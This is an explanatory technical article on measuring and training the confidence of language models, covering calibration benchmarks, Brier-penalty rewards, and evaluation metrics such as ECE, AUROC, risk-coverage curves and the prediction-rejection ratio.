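Tian and colleagues mention squared gaps in their definition of ECE, so these values are comparable only with each other. Stated confidence was better calibrated on all three sets for GPT-4, but only on trivia for Claude 1. Asking for four guesses helped both models on the two harder sets. Tian and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

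A model can also state its confidence with a phrase, such as "likely" or "almost certain", instead of a number. GPT-4's ECE on TruthfulQA was 0.241 when each phrase stood for the probability that people assigned to it in a survey. It fell to 0.082 when each phrase stood for the model's accuracy on held-out questions where it used that phrase. The second method is histogram binning, with phrases as the bins.

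In a more recent comparison, stated confidence was better calibrated than the alternatives but not clearly better at ranking answers. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had seven open models decide whether students' answers met a marking criterion. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.166, compared with 0.235 for the token probability of the verdict and 0.229 for agreement among five samples. But among the larger models, token probability had the higher AUROC on two of the three datasets, for example 0.644 against 0.612 for chemistry answers. Rescaling could correct the token probability's poor calibration, but it would not improve a weak ranking.

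None of these scores separated right from wrong gradings well. If a school accepted only the gradings with the highest stated confidence and wanted fewer than 10 percent of them to be wrong, it could use the larger models for an average of 31 percent of the answers in the best dataset and 4 percent in the worst.

### Fifteen models on the same questions

ConfidenceBench, the benchmark of ffrench-Constant and colleagues, consists of 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions in four equal groups: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model has almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They put every question to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google three times. A volunteer also answered the questions, with internet access and one minute for each. Some of the results were:

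| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Its Brier score was slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.6's before rounding, though the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are a clearer example, since they were about equally accurate but Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE was twice as high.

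Someone who picked options at random and always stated 25 percent confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy, so even a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than this baseline. A fairer test is to compare each model with a constant confidence equal to its own accuracy. That constant would score 0.212 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost exactly the model's actual score, and 0.247 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, far better than the model's 0.367. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated values were either close to 25 percent or between 80 and 100 percent.

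The questions were meant to expose errors of confidence, so these figures probably don't describe everyday use, for which few figures have been published. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for recent models from nine major families, and none included any measure of calibration.

### Too high on hard questions, too low on easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time, but the gap varied greatly between sets. On logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, GPT-4o stated 86 percent and got 36 percent right. On reading questions from a college entrance test, o3 stated 76 percent and got 98 percent right.

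These sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a set in which they could change the difficulty alone. Given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, a model predicts the person's age at death and states the probability that this prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability, so researchers can check each stated probability instead of only averages over many answers.

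With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2 percent on average, and the actual probability was 9.6 percent. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5 percent, and the actual probability was 92.0 percent. From the hardest questions to the easiest, the actual probability rose by 82 percentage points but the stated one by only 46. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard–easy effect. This limits recalibration, because a correction fitted to a mix of questions will be too weak for the hard ones and may push confidence the wrong way on the easy ones.

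The five reasoning models did much better on LifeEval than the six others. The correlation between stated and actual probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest, and the average ECE was 0.037 against 0.150. The reasoning models also used round numbers less often, with 61 percent of their values at a multiple of 5 percent. Some of them may have memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in more than 70 percent of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only one response from Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude Sonnet 3.7 still had an ECE of 0.040, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

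### A reward that favours accurate numbers

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. The usual reinforcement learning reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, doesn't do this. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p whatever confidence the model states, so the model loses no reward by always stating 100 percent.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* subtracts a penalty based on the Brier score. If a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

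$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², which equals 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is therefore

$$p\,(2q - q^2) - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

This is highest when q equals p. For an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right, the two rewards compare as follows:

| Stated confidence | Correctness only | With Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
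| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

When the stated number is accurate, the expected reward is p², which grows with p, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The formula needs the reward for correctness. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer that has a 60 percent chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 60 percent has an expected reward of −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets 0. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) includes a reward based only on the Brier score among the methods it compares.

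Replacing the Brier penalty with the log loss creates the same problem, even if the reward for correctness stays. The expected reward for the 60 percent answer is then 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, again less than the 0 for a deliberate error. A larger reward for correctness would fix this case, but the log loss has no upper limit, so for any fixed reward, a deliberate error has a higher expected reward than a serious attempt on hard enough questions.

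### What the training achieved

*Beyond Binary Rewards* applied this reward to a Qwen base model with 7 billion weights. The training data were 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of them, at least one of the necessary paragraphs was missing, so the model met many questions it had good reason to doubt. It wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence. The trained model then answered HotpotQA questions and six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense:

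| Training and score | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, answer's token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
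| Reward with Brier penalty, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The penalty removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. After training for correctness alone, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The answer's token probability separated them slightly better than the confidence trained with the penalty did, and rescaling might have fixed its calibration on HotpotQA. The confidence trained with the penalty was clearly better only on unfamiliar questions. Its ECE there was still high at 0.21, as the paper acknowledges, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question.

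Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the model trained for correctness also had to analyse its possible errors, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty still reached an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, and its responses were less than half as long.

Similar training on 15,000 maths problems lowered the ECE on maths from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost no change in accuracy. A variant first trained on 500 written examples of error analysis reached 0.08. But its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8 percent, compared with 50.9 percent without those examples, possibly because the extra step erased some of what the model had learned earlier.

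In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward to train a Llama model with 8 billion weights and tested it on five sets of factual questions. On HotpotQA, the ECE fell from 0.459 to 0.085, while accuracy stayed at about 36 percent. Across all five sets, the share of wrong answers that had a stated confidence above 0.5 fell from 90 to 3.5 percent, and accuracy rose from 35.4 to 38.0 percent.

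On TriviaQA, however, the ECE fell only from 0.242 to 0.211. The paper's averages for right and wrong answers imply that the trained model stated about 48 percent confidence on average and was right 68 percent of the time, so training had replaced overconfidence with underconfidence. The model was right much less often on the other four sets, so it may have learned a level of confidence that suits harder questions.

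Guo, Gu and colleagues also compared their reinforcement learning with methods that need less computation on another of the five datasets, 2WikiMultihopQA. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.357 to 0.185, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.036. But elsewhere they report an ECE of 0.164 for the trained model on the same dataset, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. Supervised fine-tuning on target confidence values did no better than temperature scaling and reduced accuracy. They tested the stated confidence only on factual questions.

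### Stating doubt before the answer

A confidence stated at the end comes too late to change the answer. Guo, Gu and colleagues therefore trained another version of the model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A correct answer earned 5 points without a marker and 3.5 with one, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without a marker and earned 0 with one. Writing the marker pays off if

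$$3.5\,p > 5p - 2\,(1-p)$$

which holds when p is below 4/7, or about 57 percent. The marker is thus a stated confidence with only two values. The trained model used it in 76 percent of its wrong answers, up from 39 percent before training, but also in about 36 percent of its right ones. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines both approaches by using the confidence a model states about its reasoning as well as about its final answer.

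A model can use either signal to decide when to look up documents. Over the five sets of questions, the untrained model answered 25.9 percent correctly from memory and 28.4 percent when it always searched. When it used its stated confidence to decide, it searched for only 13 percent of the questions and got 21.8 percent right. The model trained to state a percentage searched for 48 percent and got 41.6 percent right. Some of that gain may come from the training itself, since the trained model also answered somewhat better without searching.

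## How to test a confidence score on held-out data

A confidence score that works on one set of questions can fail on another, so developers need to test it on labelled examples from the use they have in mind. A basic test takes five steps:

1. Divide the labelled examples into a set for training the model, a set for fitting the confidence method and a set for testing it.
2. Define a correct answer before looking at any results.
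3. Compute the output probability as a baseline for the new score.
4. Compare the two scores on the test set, with an interval that shows how much the difference could vary by chance.
5. Repeat the comparison on data that differ from the first test set in ways that are likely in practice.

### Splitting the data

The fitting set is for everything a developer tunes, including the temperature, the threshold for withholding answers and the choice between scores. If someone tries twenty scores on the test set and reports the best one, part of that score's lead is luck. DJANGO, the collection of Python lines that Dong and colleagues used, comes divided into 16,000 training, 1,000 development and 1,805 test examples. Developers who use an existing language model need only the fitting set and the test set.

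Related examples should stay in the same set. If a student's answers appear in both the fitting set and the test set, the confidence method may learn something about that student that makes the test too easy. The same applies to questions about one document or requests from one customer.

### Deciding what counts as correct

A developer can run a program or a database query and check the result, but free-text answers need a grader, and graders make mistakes. Santilli and colleagues worked out how these mistakes affect AUROC. Let a be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated to the confidence score, their formula simplifies to

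$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a + b - 1)\left(\text{true AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and 0.70 as 0.66. Both scores look worse than they are, but the better one still has the higher AUROC.

The order can change if the grader's mistakes depend on something that also affects the confidence score, such as the length of the answer. ROUGE-L, a common automatic grader, measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", only one of the six words matches, which gives an F1 score of 0.29. Researchers often require 0.5, so this correct answer would be marked wrong. The extra words also likely make its sequence probability lower than that of "Paris" alone. Sequence probability would then appear to have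 detected an error, even though the answer is correct.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence scores with seven graders, using four language models and four sets of questions. The ranking of the scores changed with the grader. Answer length was a competitive confidence score when the graders were based on word overlap or embeddings, but it came last when the grader was a language model.

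They also had four people judge each of 450 answers. The graders whose results best matched these judgments were a large Qwen model and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. The next best was a version of ROUGE-L that only checks whether the answer contains every word of the reference. Extra words don't affect its score, but a model could be marked correct by listing several possible answers.

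Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using a language model as the grader, after checking its grades against human judgments on the same task. The grader should preferably be a different model from the one that supplies the confidence score, because otherwise the grade and the score could reflect the same misconceptions.

### Computing the baseline

Any new method can look good when compared with a poorly computed output probability. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so it rounds probabilities very close to 1 to exactly 1, and the order among those answers is lost. Jaeger and colleagues found this in a vision transformer that classified 98.8 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Switching from the usual 32-bit numbers to 64-bit numbers reduced the share of images affected by rounding from 82 percent to 2 percent and raised the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949. Developers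 should convert the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying the softmax.

Answer length is a useful second baseline for generated text. If it ranks answers about as well as the new score does, the score may mostly measure length, or the grader may be biased.

### How much of the difference is chance

The bootstrap is a simple way to estimate how much a result depends on the particular test examples. A developer draws a new test set of the same size at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculates the metric. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95 percent of the results form a 95 percent interval. To compare two scores, the developer calculates the metric for both on each redrawn set and records the difference. This is more precise than comparing two separate intervals, because a set that happens to be easy usually helps both scores.

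Resampling should also keep related answers together. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, who tested language models as graders of students' work, resampled by student, keeping all of each student's answers together. On the chemistry answers, the ECE of stated confidence was typically 0.086 lower than that of agreement between samples, with an interval from about 0.070 to 0.089.

The number of errors in the test set limits how precise the results can be. If a system answers 200 questions and gets 10 wrong, its measured error rate is 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 9 percent. The bootstrap doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs, so if a confidence method requires retraining the model, the developer should repeat the training several times.

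### Withholding the least confident answers

A threshold sweep shows what a user gains by withholding doubtful answers. The developer sorts the test answers from most to least confident and calculates the error rate among the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on. Suppose a model answers ten questions and its four errors rank fifth, eighth, ninth and tenth in confidence:

| Coverage | Answer added | Errors so far | Error rate |
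|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | right | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | right | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | right | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | right | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | wrong | 1 | 0.20 |
| 60% | right | 1 | 0.17 |
| 70% | right | 1 | 0.14 |
| 80% | wrong | 2 | 0.25 |
| 90% | wrong | 3 | 0.33 |
| 100% | wrong | 4 | 0.40 |

Plotting the last column against the first shows how error changes with coverage, and is usually called the risk-coverage curve. The error rate doesn't always fall as coverage shrinks. In this example, a user who can accept an error rate of 15 percent should let the model answer 70 percent of the questions, since answering only half would raise the error rate to 20 percent.

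The area under the curve is the average of the ten error rates, or 0.149. A random order has an expected error rate of 0.40 at every coverage, so its area is 0.40. A perfect order would put the four errors last, which gives 0.113.

Tied scores limit the choice of coverage. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues measured agreement among five samples, and in 89.5 percent of cases all five agreed. No threshold on that score can give a coverage between zero and 89.5 percent. Ties can also distort the curve. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) keeps tied answers in their original order. This is harmless if the order is random, but if the file lists correct answers first, even a constant score produces a perfect curve. Shuffling the answers before sorting prevents this.

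### The prediction-rejection ratio

Malinin and Gales use a measure that places a score between random and perfect ordering. They imagine that a person replaces each withheld answer with a correct one, and they plot the errors that remain as a share of all questions. In the example, this share starts at 0.40 and drops to 0.10 once the person has replaced the three least confident answers. It reaches zero after six. The area under this curve is 0.10. It would be 0.20 for a random order and 0.08 for a perfect one. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) is

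$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{random} - \text{score}}{\text{random} - \text{perfect}} = \frac{0.20 - 0.10}{0.20 - 0.08} = 0.83$$

A negative value means that the score tends to rank bad answers above good ones.

If every answer is either right or wrong, this ratio equals 2 × AUROC − 1. The example has an AUROC of 22/24, or 0.917, which gives the same 0.83. The ratio is therefore mainly useful for outputs that vary in quality by degree, such as translations, where AUROC would require an arbitrary line between good and bad.

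The same ratio can correspond to very different practical gains. In the main speech recognition tests of Malinin and Gales, between 55 and 75 percent of the transcripts had at most a tenth of their words wrong, while a few were very bad, and replacing those few removed much of the total error. Translation quality was spread more evenly, so even replacing the worst translations first was not much better than replacing them in random order. A developer should therefore also report the quality at the coverage the system will use.

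Published ratios are often not comparable because papers calculate them differently. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a paper on turning sentences into graphs of their meaning, uses the average quality of the outputs that remain after withholding. For the ten answers above, this gives 0.87. *ReDAct* (2026), which studies when a language model should hand a decision to another model, stops the curve once half the outputs are withheld, so that extreme withholding can't inflate the result. Averaging the six error rates from 100 down to 50 percent coverage gives 0.71. The same score on the same ten answers can therefore have a ratio of 0.71, 0.83 or 0.87.

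### When AUROC rewards extra errors

AUROC compares a model's confidence in its right answers with its confidence in its own errors, so two models that make different errors are in effect scored on different tests. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.70. A second model behaves the same way, except that it gets ten more questions wrong, with very low confidence. These errors are easy to detect, so the AUROC rises to about 0.85 even though accuracy drops to 80 percent.

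A confidence method that changes the model itself, for example by adding dropout or a new training loss, can also change the classifier's accuracy, which AUROC does not measure. Jaeger and colleagues compared ConfidNet, the network that predicts the probability of the true class, with the average output probability over 50 dropout passes. ConfidNet had the higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout had made the classifier more accurate, and it had the smaller area under the error-coverage curve, which is better, on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, the area was 0.067 for dropout and 0.073 for ConfidNet. They therefore recommended this area as the main measure for detecting a classifier's errors.

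Two years later, some of the same researchers found a flaw in it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, showed that a few confident errors can dominate the area. An error at rank r among N answers affects the error rate at every coverage from r/N upwards, so it adds

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=r}^{N}\frac{1}{t}$$

to the area. Among ten answers, an error adds 0.29 if it ranks first and 0.01 if it ranks last. Among 10,000 answers, an error at the top counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle.

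In a test on CIFAR-10, the area was better for one method than for another that had both higher accuracy and a higher AUROC. The second method made 446 errors, but the four most confident ones accounted for much of its worse result. Many of the images behind such confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the area can penalise a classifier heavily for problems in the test data.

As a remedy, Traub and colleagues divide the number of errors by all N questions instead of by the number answered. This is the curve that Malinin and Gales use, read in the opposite direction. An error at the top then counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. For right-or-wrong answers, the area under this curve is

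$$(1 - \text{AUROC})\cdot \text{acc}\,(1 - \text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{acc})^2$$

where acc is the model's accuracy. For the ten answers, this gives 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10. In a comparison of 13 confidence methods on six sets of images, replacing the old area with the new one changed the top three methods on five of the sets.

Both areas combine the model's accuracy with the quality of its confidence score. In the new version, a model with 90 percent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.70 has an area of 0.032. A model with 95 percent accuracy and random confidence has a lower, and therefore better, area of 0.025. The area is useful for choosing a whole system, but it is a poor measure of the confidence score alone, so developers should report accuracy and AUROC alongside it.

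### Rank correlation and graded answers

Spearman's rank correlation, which Dong and colleagues used to compare confidence with F1, also depends on the model's accuracy. If answers are only right or wrong, all the right answers share one rank and all the wrong ones another, so even a perfect score can't reach a correlation of 1. For a large test set without ties in the confidence score, the correlation is

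$$\rho = (2 \cdot \text{AUROC} - 1)\,\sqrt{3\,\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})}$$

The highest possible correlation is 0.87 when accuracy is 50 percent, but only 0.52 when accuracy is 90 percent. A developer who improves a model's accuracy may therefore see the correlation fall even if the confidence score ranks answers as well as before.

On DJANGO, both scores separated right lines from wrong ones well. The parser got 53.7 percent of the lines exactly right, so the maximum correlation was about 0.86. By the formula, the output probability's correlation of 0.694 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.90, and the confidence model's 0.793 to about 0.96. On IFTTT, F1 could take many values, so the correlation also depended on whether a parse with an F1 of 0.6 had higher confidence than one with 0.5. The lower correlations there don't necessarily mean that the scores were worse at finding bad parses.

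### Bins and calibration error

ECE can depend heavily on where the bin boundaries fall. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.92, and the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.78. If one bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds all the answers, its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is zero. If a boundary at 0.85 separates the two halves, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.10 in each bin, so the ECE is 0.10.

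Using more bins reveals errors that cancel out within a wide bin, but it also adds noise. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers with confidence close to 0.8, and a developer sorts them into ten bins of ten. By chance, some bins will contain seven right answers and others nine. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute gaps between accuracy and confidence, so gaps in different bins can't cancel, and the expected ECE is about 0.10. With 1,000 answers per bin, it would be about 0.01. The bootstrap doesn't remove this bias, because each redrawn set contains the original noise and adds more.

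A simulation can show how large the bias is. The developer keeps the model's confidence values but replaces the real outcomes with random ones, so that an answer with confidence 0.8 counts as right with probability 0.8. The ECE of this simulated data is what a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance. If the real ECE is no higher, the test provides no evidence of miscalibration.

SmoothECE, which Nakkiran and colleagues used to test language models, replaces the bins with a moving average. Each answer has an error y − p, where y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p is its confidence. The method spreads this error over nearby confidence values with a bell-shaped weight K of width σ, adds up the errors at every value t, and takes the total absolute size:

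$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \Bigl|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - p_i)\,K_\sigma(t, p_i)\Bigr|\,dt$$

A narrow K leaves a lot of noise, while a wide one lets errors in opposite directions cancel. SmoothECE uses the width σ at which the measured calibration error also equals σ, so it smooths over a distance about as large as the error. For the two groups at 0.82 and 0.88, this gives about 0.05. The result doesn't depend on bin boundaries, and small changes in confidence change it only slightly.

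SmoothECE has the same weakness that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in ECE. A constant score equal to the model's average accuracy still gets a value near zero, so SmoothECE should appear alongside AUROC or the Brier score.

### Changed data and large comparisons

The second test set should contain the changes the system is likely to meet. For an image classifier, these might be blurred photographs, new varieties of a known class, or objects that belong to none of its classes. Jaeger and colleagues tested a dozen confidence methods on all three kinds of change, using six sets of images. No method from the literature beat the output probability, with or without dropout, across all these tests.

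Several methods did well only on data similar to what they were designed for. On photographs from wildlife cameras, ConfidNet had an area under the error-coverage curve of 0.143, compared with 0.062 for the ordinary output probability (lower is better). Using the highest logit as the score lowered a CIFAR-100 classifier's area from 0.321 to 0.270 when the new images showed unrelated objects, but raised it from 0.070 to 0.088 on the classifier's normal test images.

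Malinin and Gales tested ensembles on several kinds of speech and text. The meeting recordings and medical texts differed from most of the training data. These are prediction-rejection ratios, multiplied by 100:

| Task | Log probability | Average token entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, clear audiobooks | 68.5 | 64.7 | 64.3 |
| Speech, difficult audiobooks | 76.0 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
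| Speech, meetings | 66.8 | 57.9 | 63.1 |
| English–German, news | 46.6 | 29.9 | 30.4 |
| English–German, medical | 45.5 | 31.1 | 38.9 |
| English–French, news | 38.7 | 26.3 | 32.3 |
| English–French, medical | 40.1 | 17.3 | 39.9 |

Disagreement here means the reverse mutual information between the ensemble members. The length-normalised log probability also led on the changed data, though its lead over disagreement was negligible on French medical translations.

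Comparisons of methods for language models are harder to interpret because studies grade answers differently. The first evaluation of LM-Polygraph, a software library that implements many of these methods, graded answers with ROUGE-L and another similarity measure in 2023. Santilli and colleagues suspect that this inflated the ranking of sequence probability. In 2025, Vashurin and others used the library to build a larger benchmark, which graded answers with AlignScore. AlignScore depends much less on length, so the rankings from the two evaluations are not directly comparable.

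Even with reliable labels, the leading method can depend on the metric. These are the averages that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues report for four larger language models grading students' answers. The last column shows the share of gradings that a school could accept while keeping the error rate below 10 percent:

| Answers and score | ECE | AUROC | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, stated confidence | 0.150 | 0.612 | 3.8% |
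| Chemistry, token probability | 0.250 | 0.644 | 0% |
| Chemistry, agreement | 0.218 | 0.563 | 0% |
| General science, stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.639 | 31.0% |
| General science, token probability | 0.215 | 0.657 | 19.8% |
| General science, agreement | 0.198 | 0.550 | 0.4% |
| Electronics, stated confidence | 0.156 | 0.635 | 16.6% |
| Electronics, token probability | 0.262 | 0.618 | 1.2% |
| Electronics, agreement | 0.249 | 0.539 | 0.1% |

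On the general science answers, token probability had the higher AUROC, but stated confidence would have let the school accept 50% more gradings. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while coverage at a low error rate depends mostly on the highest-ranked answers.

### Choosing a metric for the intended use

When a model can withhold answers, the most useful measure is the largest coverage that keeps the error rate below the required limit. The developer chooses the threshold on the fitting set, then checks coverage and error rate on the test set. AUROC or the area under the error-coverage curve is helpful while the limit is still unknown, but Cattelan and Silva point out that two such curves can cross. The better score may then depend on whether the user is cautious or wants most questions answered.

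A developer who uses the score to route doubtful questions to a stronger model should plot the combined system's accuracy against the share of questions passed on, or against the total cost. The prediction-rejection ratio overstates the benefit of routing because it counts every replacement as correct. Suppose a small model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and 12 of its 20 errors are among the 20 answers with the lowest confidence. Replacing those 20 answers with correct ones would raise the accuracy to 92 percent. If the stronger model gets 14 of the 20 questions right, the combined accuracy is 72 + 14 = 86 percent. Routing 20 randomly chosen questions is a useful baseline, since the stronger model would probably improve on some of those answers too.

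When a probability will be shown to a person, the Brier score is a good first measure. It should be clearly lower than acc × (1 − acc), the score from always stating the average accuracy (acc). For a model that is right 80 percent of the time, that baseline is 0.16. A reliability diagram or SmoothECE then shows whether the remaining problem is calibration. The developer should repeat this check for each main type of question, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.
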